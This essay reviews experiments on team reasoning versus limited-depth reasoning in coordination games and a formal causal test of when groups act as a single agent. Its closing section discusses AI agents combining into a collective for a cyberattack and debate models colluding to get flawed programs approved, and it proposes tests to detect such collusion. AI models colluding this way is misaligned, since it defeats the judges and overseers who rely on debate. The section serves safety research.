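In *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008) used games of the first kind. Their 81 participants, mostly undergraduates, played each of five games once with an anonymous partner. Each participant received their payoff, in pounds, from one game that the experimenters picked at random. The table shows a player's payoffs in Game 1, which is symmetric.

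| Player's choice | Partner picks C | Partner picks D | Partner picks E |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 9 | 6 |

C-C gives the pair the highest total. But a player who expects C can get 9 by choosing D, and a player who expects D can get 9 by choosing E. Only E is a best response to itself, so E-E is the only equilibrium, although it gives each player 2 less than C-C. The other four games have different payoffs, but in each of them C-C also gives the highest total and E-E is the only equilibrium.

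In every game, more than half of the participants chose C. The table compares the results with what limited-depth reasoners would do if level-0 players picked at random. In Game 1, for example, a level-1 player expects a payoff of 6 from C, 7 from D and about 6.7 from E, and so picks D. A level-2 player expects the other player to pick D, and so picks E.

| Game | Level 1 picks | Level 2 picks | Chose C | Chose D | Chose E |
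|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | E | 53% | 32% | 15% |
| 2 | E | E | 57% | 4% | 40% |
| 3 | C or D | D | 56% | 40% | 5% |
| 4 | C | E | 86% | 6% | 7% |
| 5 | E | E | 54% | 0% | 46% |

Games 2 and 5 provide the best evidence against limited-depth reasoning, because the theory predicts that players at every level above 0 will choose E. In Game 5, E gives a higher payoff than C whatever the other player does, as defection does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Most participants chose C in both games, but its lead over E was not statistically significant in either.

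The most striking result is that 86% of participants chose C in Game 4, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because a level-1 player would also choose C. Colman and colleagues suggest that so many chose C because C-C earned the pair £4 more than E-E, compared with £2 more in most of the other games. But the difference was also £4 in Game 1, where only 53% chose C. Their significance tests also compared C only with E, so the test for Game 3 compared the 45 participants who chose C with the 4 who chose E and left out the 32 who chose D.

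A mixed population fits the results better than either theory does alone. If 54% of players always chose C, 32% reasoned at level 1 and 14% at level 2, the three options in Game 1 would get 54%, 32% and 14% of choices, C would get 86% in Game 4, and C and E would split 54% to 46% in Games 2 and 5. The actual results were close to all of these. The mixture makes no definite prediction for Game 3, because a level-1 player is indifferent between C and D there. The percentages were fitted to these results, so they need testing on new data, but they suggest that both kinds of reasoning were present.

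The players who always chose C may not have been team reasoners. Between 76% and 88% of those who chose C in each game expected their partners to do the same. Colman and colleagues infer that these players deliberately gave up money, since each could have earned more by choosing something else. That rules out self-interest, but the players could still have been reasoning as individuals who cared about the total payoff and expected their partners to choose C, because C-C has the highest total in all five games. They could also have been engaging in social projection, in which people assume that others will choose as they do. An experimenter could separate projection from team reasoning with a game in which the best joint action requires the two players to do different things.

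### What the story changes

Before these abstract games, the same participants had made four choices, each with a short story. Each option gave one amount of money to the chooser and another to the partner, so a player earned what she gave herself plus what her partner gave her. In two stories the players were raising money for a cause, and in the other two they were trying to win a prize draw or a poker session. The cash went to the players in every case.

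The table compares option C, which had the highest total, with option D, which paid the chooser most. A few participants chose one of the three other options.

| Story | Cost to chooser of C | Gain to partner from C | Chose C | Chose D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising funds for charity | £1 | £2 | 59% | 35% |
| Campaign against a crop test site | £2 | £3 | 49% | 36% |
| Prize draw | £1 | £4 | 23% | 54% |
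| Online poker | £1 | £3 | 22% | 59% |

In the prize draw, people who chose C gave up the same amount as in the charity story and gave their partner twice as much, but fewer than half as many people chose it. The payoffs can't explain this difference, so it must come from the stories. This supports Bacharach's view that people's choices depend on how they frame a situation.

It is less clear that the stories made people think as "we". Colman and colleagues say that the standard model of social motives, in which people weigh their own payoff, the other's payoff and equality, can't express the collective motive. That is true of the reasoning that solves Hi-Lo, but in these stories a person who valued both payoffs equally would choose C without thinking about what the partner would do. The charity story might therefore have made people more generous, especially since it described the partner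 as the player's best friend, while the prize draw involved a next-door neighbour.

### Settling for nine

Games of the second kind avoid the problem of generosity, because neither player can help the other by giving something up. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports one experiment in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham. In one Amsterdam game, two players could match in four ways. Three of these paid each player 10 and the fourth paid each player 9. If they failed to match, they got nothing. The experimenters presented the options so that players could tell them apart only by their payoffs.

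A level-1 player expects her partner to choose each of the four options a quarter of the time. An option that pays 10 is then worth 2.5 to her and the one that pays 9 is worth 2.25, so she picks one of the three tens. A level-2 player does the same. But a team should choose the 9, as in the earlier game with two tens and a nine, because two players who both pick a ten average only 3.33.

Bardsley and colleagues found strong support for team reasoning in one experiment and for limited-depth reasoning in the other. Karpus and Gold report that the results favouring team reasoning came from Amsterdam and the others from Nottingham. Bardsley and colleagues suspected that other tasks in the same sessions had influenced the players. The Amsterdam tasks involved picking the odd one out, which is a good way to find the 9. The Nottingham tasks gave players more scope to pick a favourite, which may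 have drawn their attention to the tens.

This explanation also weakens the Amsterdam result as evidence for team reasoning. The level-1 prediction assumes that level-0 players choose at random. If a player thinks her partner has more than about a 27% chance of picking the odd one out, her best response is the 9. People who have just spent time looking for odd ones out might well expect that of each other, and then they don't need team reasoning to choose the 9.

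Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden used a similar design in which the options were slices of a pie and the two players' payoffs could differ. In one game, the first slice paid one player 9 and the other 10, the second reversed these payoffs, and the third paid both 9. Two level-1 players would each choose the slice that paid them 10, so they would choose different slices and get nothing. Two level-2 players would each choose the slice that paid the other player 10, and would also get nothing. A team would choose the third slice because it is the only one that pays both players the same.

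According to Karpus and Gold's account of their 2013 study, team reasoning correctly predicted the most common choice in 7 of 11 games. Limited-depth reasoning could explain 3 of those 7 and the other 4, so each theory accounted for 7 games, including 4 that the other could not explain.

Team reasoning failed in three games where the distinctive slice paid less than the other two without being any fairer, and in one game where it was less fair without paying more. Faillo and colleagues suggest that players may be less likely to identify with a group when its best plan looks wasteful or unfair, or that they may want what is best for the group but not realise that aiming for one of two identical slices will often fail. Both explanations are plausible, but they involve the two assumptions that Karpus and Gold warned about. Since either assumption can be blamed after a prediction fails, proponents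 of the theory need to specify in advance when each will apply.

One simple approach is to predict team reasoning wherever the players' interests are closely aligned. Zizzo and Tan found that a measure of alignment, based on how strongly the players' payoffs rise and fall together, could predict cooperation in some games with two actions per player. But this approach doesn't fit the results of the pie games. The players' interests were perfectly aligned in two of them, yet many people chose as a team would in one and relatively few did in the other.

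In *Focal points revisited*, Bardsley and Ule (2017) tested team reasoning against the idea that people respond to a partner who picks at random. Gold and Colman cite this experiment as evidence for team reasoning, but add that there is also evidence for the other theories.

### Testing behaviour without testing thought

All these experiments try to work out how individuals think, which is hard with people and even harder with other animals. Colman and colleagues mention honeybee scouts that find two possible nest sites and dance to show each site's location and quality. The swarm then settles on the better site. We could predict its choice by treating the swarm as one agent looking for the best home, even though no bee needs the concept "we".

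Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turn this idea into a formal test. A group counts as a collective agent if a simpler model, in which a single rational agent replaces the members, correctly predicts how the group responds when something changes. The test has four parts:

- a detailed model of the members, their payoffs and how each one chooses;
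- a simple model with one agent in place of the members;
- a rule τ that translates results in the detailed model into results in the simple one;
- a rule ω that translates interventions, such as a change in payoffs, in the same way.

The simple model passes if it makes no difference whether we translate before or after the intervention. For every intervention y that ω covers,

τ(results of y in the detailed model) = results of ω(y) in the simple model.

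If chance plays a part, the probabilities must also match. If the detailed model has several equilibria, the simple model must produce the same set of results.

The test requires interventions, such as changing the payoffs, because different ways of choosing can produce the same choices. Suppose a pair always chooses Hi-Hi when Hi pays 2 and Lo pays 1. A single agent that wants the highest payoff would do this, but so would two people who always press the left-hand button, if that button is Hi. If we raise the payoff for Lo to 3, the single agent will switch to Lo-Lo, while the two people will keep choosing Hi-Hi.

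One example from Jørgensen and colleagues has the same payoffs as Hi-Lo. Two agents share a utility function, and each plays a best response to the other. If both can choose only pure actions, the detailed model has two equilibria, but a single agent would choose only the better one. Because these results differ, the two agents are not a collective agent under this test, even though they share a goal.

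The pair passes if each agent instead chooses as though the other will respond to its choice, which is close to Stackelberg reasoning. Team reasoners would also pass when one joint action is best, since each would do her part in what a single agent would choose. If several joint actions tie for best, as in the drivers' problem, the members must also break the tie the same way.

Nearly everyone in the Hi-Lo experiments picks Hi. This doesn't show how people think, which is what the debate about team reasoning concerns, but it does suggest that pairs behave like one agent, provided that they also switch when the payoffs do. The results from Game 1 suggest the opposite. A single agent that wanted the highest total would choose C-C every time, but if 53% of players choose C and we pair them at random, only about 28% of pairs will reach C-C. Most pairs in a population can therefore fail to act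 as a team even when many of its members choose as team reasoners would.

### The actor and the critic

A group can also pursue a goal that none of its members has. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with actor-critic algorithms, a common kind of reinforcement learning program with two parts. The actor chooses an action, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's goal is a high score from the critic, and the critic's goal is accurate prediction, so neither has the group's goal of maximising reward.

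Suppose a delivery robot can take route 0 or route 1. Route 0 gets the parcel to the front door 20% of the time, and route 1 70%. Otherwise the parcel ends up at the back door. Customers tip 90% of the time when the parcel arrives at the front door and 10% when it arrives at the back. An accurate critic scores route 0 at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 and route 1 at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, so the actor takes route 1.

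Now suppose the two doors' tipping percentages are swapped, so that customers tip at the back door instead. The critic's scores become 0.74 for route 0 and 0.34 for route 1, and the actor switches to route 0. A single agent that wanted tips would have chosen the same route as the program both times. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match holds for any probabilities of reaching each door and getting a tip there, so the program passes the test with the reward as its goal.

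This answers a puzzle that Zachary Kenton and colleagues raised in 2023. A standard method for finding an agent's incentives suggests that neither part has a reason to influence where the parcel goes, since the actor aims only for a high score and the critic only for accuracy. Yet the whole program steers parcels to whichever door brings tips. We can see this incentive only when we treat the two parts as one agent.

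The proof assumes that the critic scores both routes accurately, including the one the actor doesn't take. In practice, though, the critic's accuracy depends only on the route taken. Suppose the critic wrongly scores route 1 at 0 and correctly scores route 0 at 0.26. The actor takes route 0, the critic's prediction is as good as it can be, and neither has a reason to change. They are stuck at 0.26 when they could have 0.66, much like players stuck at Lo-Lo. A real program has to try both routes often enough to avoid this.

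The simple model also leaves out the critic, so we can't use it to predict what happens if someone tampers with the critic. If we fix the critic's scores at 1 for route 0 and 0 for route 1, the actor will take route 0 no matter how customers tip. Whether the program behaves like one agent therefore depends on which interventions we consider.

### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Jørgensen and colleagues also tried their test on simulated countries. There were five, with between 99 and 412 citizens each and 1,000 in total. Every country voted on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility was

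a·q − b·q² − d·Q²,

where q is the country's own pollution and Q is the total for all five countries. The numbers a, b and d differed between citizens. Pollution therefore benefited people in the country that produced it, up to a point, and harmed everyone through the total.

The interventions lowered *a* for each citizen, as a tax or a campaign might. The simple model replaced the citizens of each country with one agent, whose utility had the same form as theirs. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences, then tested its predictions on 500 new ones. They compared these predictions with a baseline that always predicted the level of pollution without any intervention.

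They tried three voting systems. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting (VCG), citizens report their utility functions and the country chooses the option with the highest total. Citizens who change the result pay an amount equal to the others' loss, which gives everyone a reason to be honest. Suppose Ann values a new park at £5, while Bob and Cara would each pay £2 to avoid it. The park goes ahead, because 5 is more than 4, and Ann pays £4. If the park were worth only £3 to her, she could still get it by exaggerating, but she would have to pay £4 for it.

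Under median voting, the country adopts the middle vote. Under the random dictator system, the country picks a citizen at random and follows that person's preferences. The table shows the average error in predicting pollution, summed over the five countries.

| Voting system | Error with countries as agents | Error of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

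Treating countries as agents reduced the error by 95% under VCG and by 89% under median voting, but increased it by 9% under a random dictator.

The VCG result was predictable, because a VCG country maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities, which is Harsanyi's rule with equal weights. A sum of functions of this form has the same form, so the simple model is exactly right, and the error of 0.062 comes only from how the network learned it. The result for median voting is more informative, because a country that follows its middle voter is not guaranteed to behave like an agent with this kind of utility function.

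Jørgensen and colleagues attribute the failure under a random dictator to the difficulty of learning the translation, but the reason is probably that there is no stable translation to learn. Suppose half the citizens want 2 units of pollution and the other half want 10. The country will produce either 2 or 10, and a model that predicts 6 will be wrong by 4 every time. A tax on one citizen in the largest country also has no direct effect there unless that citizen is drawn, which happens one time in 412. The network may have done worse than the baseline because it learned accidental patterns in the training draws.

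A random dictatorship is still rational in the sense that, once a country has drawn its dictator, it behaves exactly like an agent with that person's utility function. But the utility function may change with each draw, and the simple model allows only one per country.

The simulation was meant as a proof of concept, and some of its assumptions made the task easier. For example, citizens and countries had utility functions of the same form. The method also assumed that a tax changed only how much a country valued its own pollution, which is correct for VCG but not necessarily for the other systems.

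### What can pass the test

An agent with a constant utility function is indifferent between all its options, so anything it does is a best response. Anything can therefore pass as an agent if we are free to choose its utility function. Jørgensen and colleagues recognise this problem and point out that a constant utility function gives no useful predictions.

They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose rule for choosing differs in at least two situations. This excludes a thermostat, which always turns on the heating at the same temperature. They also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if all its members follow fixed rules, provided the translation keeps all the information the group acts on.

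The definition still counts some odd things as agents. When the climate becomes wetter, a river may cut a new channel, so that the same storm then sends water a different way. The river's "rule" has changed, and it counts as a non-trivial agent if we give it a constant utility function. To exclude it, we have to require a utility function that makes definite predictions, and test them on interventions we didn't use to choose the function. The simulation of the five countries did both.

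The freedom to choose ω raises a similar problem. Suppose two selfish players in the Prisoner's Dilemma each pay a fine for defecting. Before the fine, defecting always raises a player's payoff by 1, so both defect when the fine is below 1 and cooperate when it is above 1. A single agent that controlled both actions and valued each defection at 1 minus the fine would make the same choices. The two players therefore pass the test for changes in the fine, although each cares only about their own payoff. The pair's "goal" is the game's potential function. With no fine, this function ranks mutual defection highest, although that is the worst outcome for the pair.

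Jørgensen and colleagues impose no general limits on ω, because they think such limits should depend on the context. They also accept that a group without a common objective, such as a market, might count as a collective agent. So passing the test shows that an observer can predict the group's response to certain changes by pretending that it is one agent, but not that the members cooperate, share a goal or benefit from being in the group.

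### Groups of language models

Jørgensen and colleagues developed the test mainly because they worry that several simple AI systems might form a collective agent whose goals and abilities differ from those of any one system. For example, agents that are each harmless might combine their abilities to carry out a cyberattack. An observer who checked the agents one at a time could miss this, just as someone who examined the actor and the critic separately could miss the program's interest in tips.

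One application is to debates between language models. In a safety method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. The method depends on the models really being opponents, because if they collude, they in effect become one agent with a goal of its own.

Suppose one model argues to a judge that a program is safe and another argues that it isn't. A tester puts a serious flaw in half of the programs. If the models are competing, the second should point out the flaws, and the judge should approve fewer of the flawed programs. If the judge approves flawed programs as often as the others, the models' behaviour fits a single agent that wants the programs approved. But the second model may be unable to find the flaws. The tester can check this by asking it to inspect the same programs alone. If it finds the flaws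 then but doesn't mention them in debates, collusion becomes more likely.

Testing language models in this way is difficult in practice because a trained model will not respond to a new reward unless someone retrains it or tells it about the change. If nobody does, the members of a team follow fixed rules, and the team can't count as a non-trivial agent however well it works together. A tester therefore has to decide whether to study how the team behaves after more training or how it reacts to new instructions.

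The mathematics also describes agents that have reached an equilibrium. Agents that are still learning may cycle through the same behaviours as they respond to each other's changes, and the theory doesn't cover this. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest allowing for agents that choose only approximately the best action. For large systems, they also suggest treating each model's whole way of behaving as a single move in a smaller game, which is easier to analyse.

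Coordination games need particular care when the players are copies of the same model. If two copies receive the same prompt and their choices involve no randomness, they will always match, both in Hi-Lo and in the drivers' problem, where team reasoning doesn't determine which side to choose. Their success in Hi-Lo could therefore come from being identical rather than from wanting what is best for the pair.

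A tester can separate these explanations by giving each copy the options in a different random order, with different labels. Copies that rely on position or labels will then often fail to match. Copies that look for the best joint action can still find Hi by its payoff, but they should do no better than chance in the drivers' problem. As with people, the tester still couldn't tell from success in Hi-Lo whether the copies reason as a team or at level 1. To find out, the tester would need a game like the one with three tens and a nine.
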